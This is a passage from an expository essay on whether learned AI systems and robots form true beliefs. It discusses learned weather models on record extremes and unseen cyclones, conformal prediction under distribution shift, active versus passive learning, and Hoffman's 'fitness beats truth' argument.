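Lowering the threshold to 0.4 °C would catch this drift, but it would also make the robot reject more true readings. The Air France aircraft had a rule that rejected true readings. Its computers treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, which is slower than an airliner normally flies. During the stall, the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalling.

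## What happens when the environment does something new?

Like the Air France computers, a learned model can go wrong when something unusual happens, especially something absent from its training data. Few fields are better for studying this than weather forecasting. Satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations measure the atmosphere all day, most of the instruments are calibrated, and anyone can check a forecast within days.

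### What weather models learn from

Traditional forecasts come from programs that solve the equations for how air, heat and moisture move. Most learned weather models contain no such equations. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which a network takes the state of the whole atmosphere and predicts its state 6 to 24 hours later. For longer forecasts, the network's output becomes its next input. The network is trained on about 40 years of data from a reanalysis.

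A reanalysis is a reconstruction of past weather. Instruments leave large gaps, especially over oceans, so a physical model makes a short forecast and observations then correct it. Most learned weather models train on ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They therefore learn from a blend of instrument readings and a physical model's output, and they usually start each forecast from a similar blend.

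Learning systems learn very well from recorded measurements. *GraphCast* (2022) reports that a learned weather model beat the best single-run physical forecasts on 90% of 1,380 targets and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

Some newer models forecast directly from observations. *Aardvark weather* (2024) describes one that produces a forecast in about a second on four graphics processors. ECMWF's main physical forecast takes about 1,000 node-hours (hours of work by one machine in a supercomputer). Aardvark outperformed operational physical systems on several tasks, but it was still trained to match ERA5. GraphDOP, which ECMWF researchers presented in 2024, uses only observations, both to learn and to start its forecasts. Its developers reported useful forecasts up to five days ahead, and a successor, AIFS-DOP, followed in June 2026. A network can therefore learn a good deal about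 the weather without a physical model, but the models that made learned forecasts famous were trained on reanalysis.

Models trained on a reanalysis also learn its errors. ERA5 divides the world into cells about 28 km wide, which is too coarse for the strongest winds of a tropical cyclone, so both ERA5 and the models trained on it underestimate those winds. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, addressed this by adding a second source, an expert-compiled table of nearly 5,000 cyclones. The table takes up about 10 megabytes, compared with 20 terabytes for the atmospheric data. Their model, WeatherNext Cyclones, predicted storm intensity better than a specialised American physical model with much finer resolution. Its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's set of physical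 forecasts.

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested FGN, a network of the same type but without the table, on cyclones from 2025. It located the storm more accurately than ECMWF's physical forecasts in about 90% of the 41 cases they could compare, but it still tended to underestimate the peak winds.

### Storms stronger than any in training

The cyclone errors above could come from coarse data. To find out whether a model can predict a storm stronger than any it has learned from, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed the strong storms from the training data. They trained FourCastNet, a learned weather model, on five versions of ERA5 for 1979–2015:

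- the full data
- the data without any sample in which air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removes roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5 (5 is the strongest)
- a control of the same size, with other samples removed at random
- two versions without strong cyclones in only one region, the North Atlantic or the Western Pacific

They trained five networks on each version, then tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Stronger storms have lower pressure at their centres, and Category 5 corresponds to less than about 970 hectopascals in ERA5.

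For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the researchers started each version's five networks from 51 slightly different states, which gave 255 forecasts per version. With the full data and with the control, almost all the forecasts reached Category 5. With no strong cyclones in training, every forecast showed the storm weakening at first, and its pressure stayed above 980 hectopascals. Results for the other storms were similar. Even when the starting state contained a cyclone stronger than any in training, the networks predicted that it would weaken towards the range in the training data.

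These networks predicted ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones as well as the others did, so the problem would not have shown up in average scores.

The two regional versions did much better. Networks whose training data included strong cyclones only outside the Western Pacific still predicted that Western Pacific storms would intensify, and for 3 of 13 storms they did about as well as networks trained on the full data. Examples of low pressure alone didn't help. The data without strong tropical cyclones still included many storms with pressures below 988 hPa outside the tropics, but those storms get their energy in a different way. Success seems to depend on whether the training data contain the same process somewhere, even if it has never happened in that place. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines a real example, the unprecedented rain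 in Dubai in 2024, which GraphCast predicted well.

Even the networks with the full data did not learn all the physics. In a real cyclone, the pressure difference that pulls air inwards roughly balances the forces that push it outwards. In the networks' forecasts, this balance failed within about 200 km of the centre. As with the simulated planets, the predictions were fairly good even though the forces were wrong.

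### Record heat, cold and wind

Even when no one removes storms from the training data, real weather can exceed its range, and does so more often as the climate warms. For *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2020 in which ERA5 showed a value beyond the 1979–2017 record for that grid cell and month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can set records in many neighbouring cells.

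Across all weather, GraphCast and another learned model, Fuxi, predicted temperature better than HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast, at most forecast ranges. For record-breaking weather, HRES beat all the learned models at nearly every range. The learned models predicted too few records, and the more a heat record exceeded the old one, the more they underestimated it. Different learned models also tended to fail on the same events. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

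Three replies published in October 2026, one of them co-written by Zhang, argue that the test was unfair to models that predict an average. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C, and the record is 41. The single forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the mean, 39 °C. If the temperature reaches 42, this forecast is 3 °C too low, although no better one was available. In a test limited to record days, such forecasts will be too low, and the gap will grow with the size of the record.

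HRES instead calculates one possible future, so it will sometimes predict 42 °C, including on days that turn out cooler. A test restricted to real records doesn't count those false alarms. Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and also tested occasions when the forecast itself exceeded the record, where HRES still did better. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted both kinds of error for 2022. For heat, they found:

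| Model | Records it missed | Predicted records that didn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| HRES (physical) | 47% | 65% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% |

Which model is best depends on how harmful each kind of error is. HRES did best on a score that counts only real records. At longer ranges the learned models did better on a score that includes false alarms, but this score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss. A city that opens cooling centres might well prefer to penalise misses more heavily. Biegert and colleagues also found that all the models contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes.

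A fairer comparison uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent a range of possible futures. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, found that 39–45% of heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physical ensemble. For WeatherNext 2, a learned ensemble, the figure was 9–17%. A standard statistical correction reduced the physical ensemble's figure to 9–16%, so on this measure its main fault was that its range was too narrow. But the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, and the learned ensembles still had better overall scores.

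Wessel and colleagues defined records relative to 1979–2017, but the version of WeatherNext 2 in the public archive for 2022 had trained on data through 2021, so some of their records may have been inside its training range. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, avoided this by defining records relative to 1979–2021. When scored against ERA5, all four learned ensembles they tested still beat the physical one on heat and cold records, but the results for wind were mixed.

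The advantage for heat grew as the threshold rose further above the old record. But at the highest threshold there were only 28 cases to predict, and most of the improvement came from giving less probability to extremes that didn't happen. This makes a forecast better, but it is weak evidence that the models can predict an unprecedented heatwave when one is coming.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also repeated their comparison using the starting states of ECMWF's operational forecasts, instead of ERA5, as the record of past weather. Like ERA5, these states combine observations and physics. The number of heat records over land fell from 5,129 to 3,514, and the number of wind records rose from 2,971 to 5,838. In an older set of single forecasts, the learned models predicted record temperatures better than HRES when judged against ERA5, but worse when judged against the operational data. Neither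 data set is a direct measurement of the weather, so Wessel and colleagues checked their results against weather stations, which confirmed them.

The replies suggest that past records don't generally limit what the models can predict, at least for heat. But they don't explain the result of the cyclone experiment. All of its networks had the same design and training objective, so a preference for averages can't explain why only those trained without strong storms failed so badly. A local heat record may also be less new than it seems if the model has learned from hotter places. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) provides more evidence of trouble with rare events. It reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physical models overall, but did worse on the few storms that turned suddenly.

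### The limit set by chaos

Some future weather is beyond any model, however complete its training data, because small errors in the starting state grow. Suppose they double every two days. An initial error E₀ then becomes

E(t) = E₀ · 2^(t/2)

after t days, and the forecast stops being useful when this reaches some limit E*. That happens at

t = 2 log₂(E*/E₀).

Each time better instruments make the initial error ten times smaller, the forecast stays useful for 2 log₂ 10 ≈ 6.6 more days. Each improvement is harder than the last, but this formula puts no limit on how long a forecast can stay useful.

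In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz explained why there may be a limit to how far ahead the real atmosphere can be predicted. Errors in small patterns grow faster than errors in large ones. A mistake about a thundercloud can ruin the forecast for that cloud within an hour, then spread to the surrounding storm system and eventually to weather across a continent. Better instruments reduce the error by measuring smaller patterns, but the remaining error grows faster at those smaller scales.

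Suppose an error in patterns 1,000 km across takes five days to ruin the forecast for the largest ones. An error in patterns half that size must first spread to the 1,000 km ones, and suppose this takes 0.63 times as long, a ratio that a standard theory of turbulence gives. Measuring the 1,000 km patterns accurately would then gain 3.2 days, measuring the 500 km patterns another 2.0, and so on. With infinitely many halvings, the total is

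5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

These numbers are only an illustration, but Lorenz calculated that even the largest weather patterns can be predicted only a little over two weeks ahead. If he was right, no affordable set of sensors could support a reliable belief that it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon two months from now. A forecaster could still say there is a 30% chance of rain and be well calibrated.

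Learned weather models don't reproduce the way small errors grow in physical models. Hassanzadeh and colleagues gave several learned models starting states that differed by smaller and smaller amounts. The smallest differences grew fastest in physical models, but in the learned models differences of every size grew at about the same rate, as in the simple formula where errors double at a fixed interval. Anyone who used such a learned model to estimate the benefit of better instruments would therefore overestimate it.

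The researchers think this flaw partly explains why learned models forecast so well. The training data leave out the smallest and fastest patterns, so a network learns their usual effect on large patterns without their rapidly growing errors. The version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one-hour version, whose errors grew more realistically, did so for only 2.0 days. Some of that drop may come from applying an imperfect network 24 times as often. But in a simplified simulated atmosphere, networks trained on complete data also had more realistic error growth and much worse forecasts than those trained on large patterns alone.

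Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict earlier weather from later weather. The equations of a physical model break down almost at once when run backwards, because friction and mixing erase the details needed to reconstruct earlier weather. The networks' reconstructions stayed useful for 6.5 days into the past.

### Can a system tell that conditions are new?

A car heading into low sun has much less time to wait for better readings than a weather forecaster does. In October 2024 the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The regulator asked, among other things, whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately. A system that detects poor visibility can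 slow down or hand over to the driver, even when it can't make out the road.

One common method is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points and see whether they disagree. Where the data determine the answer, the models should agree. Elsewhere nothing forces them to, so their predictions may spread out. If model k predicts a mean μₖ with variance σₖ², the variance of the combined prediction is

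average of σₖ² + variance of the μₖ.

The first term is the uncertainty in the models' own predictions, and the second is the spread between those predictions. Suppose three models predict that the cold store will reach 6, 9 and 12 °C, each with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The first term is 1 and the second is 6, so the combined standard deviation is √7, or about 2.6 °C. WeatherNext Cyclones uses several independently trained networks for this reason.

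Disagreement between networks is a useful warning, but agreement doesn't show that their predictions are right. The five FourCastNet networks trained without strong cyclones in their data had different starting points, yet all predicted that Hurricane Lee would weaken. They had the same gap in their training. Hansen and Wang's warning signals have a similar weakness.

The system could also compare its input with its training data. An alarm for tropical pressures below 988 hectopascals would have sounded when the researchers started a forecast in the middle of a strong cyclone. It would not have sounded a day or two earlier, when the storm was still ordinary, even though what it would become was new to the system. The designer would also have to think of checking the tropics separately, because such low pressures were common outside them.

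Conformal prediction is a way to put a guaranteed margin of error around a model's predictions. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed it from the late 1990s, and it works with any model, including a bad one. The engineer takes n past cases that the model did not train on and records the size of the error in each. To cover the truth with probability 1 − α, the engineer finds the error q that ranks

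k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

when the errors are in order from smallest to largest. (The brackets mean rounding up.) The interval for a new case is the model's prediction plus or minus q.

With 99 past cases and a target of 90%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error was 1.2 °C and the robot now predicts 4 °C, the interval runs from 2.8 to 5.2 °C. This works because the new case brings the number of errors to 100, and if its error is equally likely to have any rank, it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. A worse model has larger errors and so gets wider intervals, but the guarantee still holds.

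The argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change how probable they are. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve around zero, and then the compressor starts to fail and their spread doubles. Intervals that used to contain the truth 90% of the time will now contain it only about 59% of the time. The calculation does not show this change, so someone has to check the predictions to find it.

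The guarantee has two other limits, even when conditions stay the same. First, it holds only on average across all cases. If the door is open in 5% of cases, the intervals could contain the true value 94% of the time when the door is closed and only 14% of the time when it is open, and still reach 90% overall. Second, the guarantee applies to whatever the engineer recorded as the truth. If the past temperatures came from the drifted thermometer, it applies to the thermometer's next reading, not the actual air temperature.

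An engineer who can estimate how much more common each kind of situation has become can relax the assumption by weighting the past cases in proportion. This doesn't help with a situation that isn't among the past cases. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed another method in 2021, which widens the intervals after each miss and narrows them slightly after each success. Over a long run, the share of misses approaches the target even if conditions keep changing.

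Widening error margins after mistakes suits weather forecasting well, because forecasters can measure the true temperature the next day and one miss is usually tolerable. A self-driving car would have to make mistakes before its margins widened, and while it is driving, nobody measures the true positions of objects its cameras miss.

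## Does acting through a body make beliefs more reliable?

A driver who can't tell whether a dark patch on the road is a shadow or a hole can slow down and move to one side for a better view. A robot can do the same, and it can also push an object to see what happens. There is good evidence that both abilities help a system learn. But much of that evidence comes from measuring skill at a task, and skill can improve while some of the system's beliefs stay false.

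### A step to the side

A box 10 cm wide at a distance of 1 m and a crate 1 m wide at 10 m both fill about 5.7° of a camera's view. If they have the same shape and colour, a single photograph can't show which one is there. But if the camera moves a distance b to the side, the direction of an object at distance D changes by an angle θ, where

tan θ = b/D.

After a step of 10 cm, the direction of the box has changed by about 5.7° and that of the crate by only 0.6°. This effect is called parallax, and a robot can use it to calculate an object's distance as b/tan θ, where b is the length of the step and θ is the change in direction.

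The robot's estimate of distance depends on how accurately it measures its own movement. If its wheels slip and it moves 5 cm while recording 10 cm, the direction of the box changes by 2.9°, and the robot concludes that the box is 2 m away. The object also has to stay still. If the crate slid 90 cm in the opposite direction while the robot moved, its direction would change by 5.7°, the same as the box's when the wheels don't slip.

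Animals therefore need to separate the effects of their own movements from changes in the world. Pezzulo and colleagues describe how many brains send a copy of each motor command to the sensory systems, which use it to cancel the changes that the movement should cause. Any changes that remain probably come from outside. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) reviews experiments in which people saw the same ambiguous moving pattern differently depending on whether they moved their own heads or an experimenter moved their heads for them. So the motor command affects what people see, but this difference doesn't show which way of seeing the pattern is more accurate.

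The parallax formula works equally well if somebody else carries the camera, as long as the robot has a record of the path. But a robot that chooses its own movements can move to get the view it needs when it is uncertain, instead of relying on recordings that happen to include it.

### Pushing the needle

The needle of a barometer usually falls before a storm. A model that learns from recordings can use this to predict storms, but it might also predict that pushing the needle down will cause one. A robot can test that prediction by pushing the needle down and observing whether a storm follows.

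Suppose that, in the recordings, storms come on 10% of all days and follow 60% of the days when the needle falls by itself. The robot then pushes the needle down on 50 days picked at random. If the needle only indicates the weather, about 5 storms should follow. If a low needle causes storms 60% of the time, there should be about 30. The robot has to pick the days at random because, if it pushed the needle only under dark skies, many storms would follow even if the needle didn't cause them.

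Pushing the barometer's needle is the kind of intervention that can identify causes when passive recordings can't. But it shows only that the needle doesn't cause storms, and the robot can't change the air pressure over a city to find out what does. The push also makes the barometer's reading wrong until the needle returns to its place.

### Kittens in a carousel

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether animals have to move themselves to learn to see depth. They raised kittens in the dark, apart from three hours a day in a lit carousel. One kitten could walk, and its walking pulled a second kitten around, so both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then put the kittens on a "visual cliff", a glass surface with a shallow drop under one side and a deep one under the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side, while the passive ones showed no sign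 of distinguishing the two sides.

In a follow-up to the carousel experiment, the researchers let each kitten see with one eye while it walked and with the other while it rode. The same kitten then passed the test with the first eye and failed with the second, so a general reluctance to move, caused by riding, can't explain why the passive kittens failed.

Bermejo and colleagues report that other researchers found the carousel result particularly hard to replicate. One group suspected that the passive kittens had paid less attention. They gave some kittens toy cars to watch and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both sets of kittens learned to distinguish the two sides without walking, while kittens that had as much light but less to interest them did not. Attention might also explain the difference between the two eyes, if the kittens paid less attention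 while riding.

Even without this dispute, the visual cliff would be an imperfect test of belief. A kitten that steps onto the deep side may have misjudged the depth, or it may see the drop but not have learned to guide its paws by sight.

Held's experiments with people are easier to interpret. His participants looked through a prism that shifted everything sideways, and marked where the corners of a square seemed to be. They learned to correct their errors after watching their hand as they moved it, but not after watching it as an experimenter moved it. Later studies found that people learned to correct their errors in both cases, and some found that they did so without any movement. One explanation is that people could see their hand in one place and feel it in another, which was enough to reveal the error. On this view, movement helps by making the mismatch easier to notice. According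 to Bermejo and colleagues, researchers came to regard people's own movements as useful but not essential for this kind of learning.

### A million hours of watching, 62 hours of action

V-JEPA 2, a world model from Meta, learned mostly by watching. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025) trained its encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip, and the model learned to predict an encoding of what was missing. The trained model was very good at anticipating what people in a kitchen would do next, but its predictions didn't account for any action a robot might choose.

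The researchers therefore kept the encoder fixed and trained a second network on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. People had steered the arm by remote control. The recordings included the arm's position in each frame, so the researchers could calculate every movement.

The researchers gave the model a photograph of the goal. It predicted the results of many possible movements, and the arm made the one whose predicted result was closest to the goal. The system then took a new picture and planned again. The researchers tested this method on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, and compared it with Octo, a model that had learned to copy recorded actions.

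| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasping a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasping a box | 25% | 0% |
| Picking up a cup and placing it | 80% | 15% |
| Picking up a box and placing it | 65% | 10% |

Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, but V-JEPA 2's lead on the harder tasks is large. Passive video can evidently supply much of what a robot needs, as long as some other data show the effects of actions.

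The perfect score for reaching is weaker evidence that the model's beliefs about movement are true. In one example from Assran and colleagues, the arm had to move 10 cm, but the model's predictions favoured a movement of about 5 cm. This error hardly matters when the system takes a new picture after every movement. If the arm covers half of the remaining distance each time, it will be within about 1.3 cm of the goal after three movements. The error would matter much more in a long plan without new pictures, and the researchers report that errors build up over longer predictions.

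V-JEPA 2 also never chose an action while it was learning. Its results support the view that a system needs data about actions, but they don't show that it has to collect the data itself.

### Does it matter who chooses the actions?

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, ran a software analogue of the carousel experiment. On 31 simulated tasks, including walking, moving objects and simple games, they compared three agents that did the same amount of training. An active agent learned from the results of its own actions. A "tandem" agent received the same data in the same order and differed only in the random numbers it started from. A passive agent had access to all the active agent's data from the beginning.

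The tandem and passive agents generally performed worse, and their world models made larger errors along the paths they took. In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The places along its route had a median of 650 visits in the training data, compared with 37 for those along the tandem agent's route.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to the agents learning to act by practising inside their own world models. If a model wrongly predicts a reward somewhere, its agent learns to go there. The active agent then discovers the mistake, and the new data correct its model. The tandem agent makes different mistakes, but its data show only what happened to the active agent, so nothing corrects them. When the tandem agent is tested, one bad action takes it somewhere unfamiliar, where its model is worse and leads to further bad actions.

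This is good evidence that acting corrects beliefs, but only the beliefs an agent acts on. The researchers measured each model's errors along its own agent's path, so the active agent's model may have been no better in the rest of the maze. False beliefs about the environment also can't fully explain why the tandem and passive agents performed worse, because they still did so when they trained with a world model equivalent to the active agent's.

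One of the other agents could collect its own data when its model's errors were high, and it caught up with the active agent after adding only about 6% to the recordings. Learning from recordings of exploration also helped, even though the agent had not done the exploring itself.

Demonstrations by experts were not enough by themselves. Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, explain why with a measure of how much the actions in a data set reveal about what happens next. For a present state s, an action a and a next state s′, it is

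I(A; S′ | S) = average of D_KL( p(s′ | s, a) ‖ p(s′ | s) ),

where D_KL measures how much the prediction changes when the action is known.

Suppose the robot in the cold store recordings closes the door every time it finds the door open. A model can then predict that the door will be closed without using the action, and the measure is zero. If the robot had closed the door on a random half of those occasions, each action would supply one bit of information. If it had closed the door 95% of the time, the average would be about 0.29 bits.

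Bateman and colleagues prove that, for a given mix of situations and actions, this number limits how much knowing the action can improve any model's predictions. A model trained on the first set of recordings could therefore predict a closed door even when the robot plans to leave it open. The theorem does not rule out a model that applies here what it learned about doors elsewhere.

Their remedy is similar to Hansen and Wang's curious controller. A program looks for actions whose effects are unclear from the existing data, and tries them. In a simulated task with a robot arm, 500 such attempts and 3,000 demonstrations produced a model that followed commands to the arm's gripper as well as one trained on 300,000 demonstrations. But demonstrations alone did reach the same performance when there were enough of them, and a model that correctly predicts where the gripper will go may still be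 wrong about the weight of the box the gripper is holding.

An agent can also choose its experience badly. *World Action Verifier* (2026) compares several strategies for choosing 100 new interactions per round. One strategy, based on the world model's recent progress, chose too many interactions that the model already predicted well. Choosing interactions where the world model disagreed with a model trained on video worked better. The comparison focuses on the round in which the strategies differed most, so the usual advantage may be smaller.

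### What a body costs

When Held's participants took off the prism, they made errors in the opposite direction. Learning to judge positions correctly with the prism had made them worse at judging positions without it. V-JEPA 2 has a similar weakness. It has to infer from the picture which way the robot arm will move, and it often can't when the base of the arm is out of view. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

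A change in how the body moves can cause the same trouble. Infants who learned to avoid a risky staircase while crawling don't automatically avoid it when they begin to walk.

A body also affects which facts a system learns about. Animals perceive what Gibson called affordances, the possibilities for action their surroundings offer. These depend on the animal as well as the surroundings, so a tall robot and a short one can have different but equally true beliefs about which shelves they can reach. A very simple animal's model may contain little else. Pezzulo and colleagues give the example of the worm *C. elegans*, which has fewer than 400 neurons. Most of the variation in the neurons' activity corresponds to the worm's own movements, such as crawling forwards, reversing and turning, and not to the world around it.

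An agent that gathers its own data can also preserve its mistakes. If a warehouse robot finds a pallet blocking an aisle and avoids that aisle from then on, it will never learn that staff moved the pallet an hour later. A robot that watched recordings from every aisle would see that the pallet was gone.

Actions can produce evidence for a false belief. Suppose the robot controls the compressor and uses the drifted thermometer to try to keep the store at 4 °C. It cools the air until the display shows 4.0, but the air is then at 5.5 °C. The robot predicts that the next reading will be 4.0, and it is. The better the robot controls the temperature, the more often the readings will confirm its false belief that the store is below 5 °C.

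Contact with the world also damages the equipment a robot learns with. If a collision turns its camera by 2°, the robot will misplace an object 10 m away by about 35 cm. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) see this vulnerability as an advantage. They argue that an agent that can be damaged or destroyed has to keep its options open over a long time, which requires a detailed model of causes and effects.

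Christov-Moore and colleagues propose this idea and a plan for testing it, but they don't report any experiments. *C. elegans* is a reason for caution, since it is as mortal as any animal and survives with a very limited model. But the proposal concerns agents that must survive for a long time in changing surroundings, which may require true beliefs about more things.

### Is a body necessary?

Pezzulo and colleagues use biology to argue for active experience. A child handles cups and breaks a few before learning the word "fragile", so the child understands the word through what happens to things. Most AI systems for robots start with language instead and learn mostly from data that people selected, while an animal's experience depends on what it does and what it is curious about.

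This is a plausible account of how animals come to know things, but it doesn't show that machines have to learn in the same way. Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether passive training will run into fundamental limits, and that active and passive learning may lead to similar representations of some subjects, such as space.

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that intelligence doesn't require a body. They define intelligence as having motivation, being able to predict, understanding causes, and learning from experience. In their view, a program that can act on the internet could meet all four conditions. It could write code, run it and learn from the result, or try several ways of earning money and keep the ones that work. Its symbols would still need grounding in something outside them, which could be digital.

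The conclusion depends heavily on how intelligence is defined, and anyone who thinks intelligence includes a feel for physical objects will reject it. Ma and Narayanan accept that a body may be necessary for physical intuition, but deny that intelligence requires it. They also expect that AI will probably achieve intelligence with a body first, because a digital world as rich as the physical one is hard to build. Their concession about physical intuition matters to the question of truth because beliefs about cups, crates and milk concern physical things.

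Both sides think that a system learns about causes by acting and observing the results. They disagree about whether it has to do this in the physical world.

Giving a trained system a body is one way to test how much it can learn without one. In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli and Martins (2026) let OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a model trained on text and images, steer a small wheeled robot. At each step, the model received a picture from the robot's camera and chose to drive forwards, reverse or turn. It found and touched a toy penguin in four of five attempts, and failed once because the robot got stuck on a table leg. When told to knock the penguin over, it succeeded in two of five attempts.

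Some of GPT-5.1's beliefs about movement were right. After the robot drove so far forward that the penguin went out of view, GPT-5.1 correctly concluded that the penguin was now off to the left. After a collision, GPT-5.1 backed the robot up to see whether the penguin had fallen, found it still standing, and hit it again. Sutton's doorway robots never checked their results this way.

But later in one of the runs, the robot turned too little to bring the penguin back into view. GPT-5.1 noticed a different penguin in the distance, apparently mistook it for the first one, and drove towards it. A robot that touches the wrong penguin may complete its mission with a false belief about where the first one is.

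The study is small, with one model and no comparison system, and outsiders can't fully check what a commercial model learned from. Still, its results are hard to reconcile with the strongest claim for embodiment, that a system without a body can't form true beliefs about how movement changes what it sees. A model can learn some of this from what people have written and photographed.

A system can also act on the physical world without having a body in the usual sense. A program on a distant server that controlled the compressor and read the thermometers could learn how the compressor affects the temperature just as well as a robot standing in the room. But it couldn't step sideways to see behind a crate, or pick up a carton to find out whether the milk had frozen.

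## Does training for success produce true beliefs?

Engineers could reward the cold-store robot for results, for example by giving it one point for each carton of milk that is still good when it leaves the store. Training would then favour whatever internal states help the robot earn points. If false beliefs about the temperature spoil milk, it seems training should remove them. People have long made a similar argument about evolution. An animal that mistakes a tiger for a rabbit won't live long, so natural selection should have made our senses broadly accurate.

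### Middle or extreme

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues think this argument is wrong. Suppose an animal needs salt, and the places where it feeds contain between 0 and 100 units. Too little salt is harmful and so is too much, so the usefulness of an amount r is highest at 50:

f(r) = 50 − |r − 50|.

All amounts are equally common. The animal has to choose between two places, and its senses can give it only two signals.

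If the signals mean "less than 50" and "more than 50", they don't help at all, because the average usefulness is 25 in both cases. But suppose they mean "middle" (25 to 75 units) and "extreme" (everything else). The average usefulness is then 37.5 for a middle place and 12.5 for an extreme one. At least one of the two places is a middle one three times out of four, so the animal gets an average of

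0.75 × 37.5 + 0.25 × 12.5 = 31.25.

The second animal does 25% better, although it can't distinguish 10 units from 90. Hoffman compares the senses to the icons on a computer desktop, which make the machine easier to use by hiding how it works. He calls this the interface theory of perception.

However, "middle" is a true description of a place with 60 units, just as "more than 50" is. Both animals have true beliefs, but about different facts. The example shows that selection for success can determine which facts an agent represents without making its beliefs false. The choice of facts can still matter, since a robot that perceives shelves only as "right for milk" or "wrong for milk" can't tell the manager whether to turn the cooling up or down.

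### What the theorem compares

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, a paper that Hoffman co-wrote, prove a more general result. They compare two strategies for choosing between percepts, the states that an animal's senses can be in. The "truth" strategy finds the most probable state of the world for each percept and chooses the percept whose most probable state is most useful. The "fitness-only" strategy averages over all the possible states:

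F(x) = Σ_w f(w) P(w | x),

where x is the percept, w is a state of the world and f(w) is how useful that state is.

One of their examples involves three foods. We can imagine that the two percepts are smells:

| Food | Share of all food | Usefulness | Chance of a sweet smell | Chance of a sour smell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 20 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| B | 3/7 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| C | 3/7 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

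A sweet smell most likely comes from food B and a sour one from food C. Since B is more useful than C, the truth strategy chooses the sweet smell, which is worth 5 on average. The sour smell is worth 6.6 on average, because it comes from the rare and very nourishing food A one time in five. The fitness-only strategy therefore chooses the sour smell and does better.

The theorem concerns usefulness functions and prior probabilities picked at random. With n percepts, the probability that the fitness-only strategy strictly beats the truth strategy is at least

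(n − 3)/(n − 1).

This lower bound is a third for four percepts and 98% for 101. For two or three percepts it is zero or less, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the animal with two salt signals. The proof also treats the percepts that the two strategies rank highest as randomly paired, which is doubtful because both rankings depend on the same usefulness function.

A more basic problem is that the truth strategy leaves out most of what the animal could believe. It loses because the animal acts as if the most probable state were certain. An animal with accurate beliefs about all the probabilities would also choose the sour smell.

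A defender can reply that the successful animal doesn't need beliefs about foods, because evolution could build in the numbers 5 and 6.6. I think this is the real challenge to the argument from evolution, but it works only while the usefulness of each food stays the same. Prakash and colleagues hold that their theorem also covers changing usefulness, because the fitness-only strategy does at least as well at every moment. But an animal needs P(w | x), which is information about the world, to calculate new averages whenever f changes.

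### Agents with more than one goal

Martínez (2019), in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, argues that Hoffman's conclusion holds only for agents with very simple connections to the world, such as those that respond to a single cue. When usefulness depends on several pieces of information that arrive separately, an agent does best by first working out the objective facts. For example, 3 °C is good for milk but bad for bananas. If a robot learns the temperature from a thermometer and a crate's contents from its label, it needs a signal for the temperature itself, because a signal for "good temperature" won't work for both kinds of crate.

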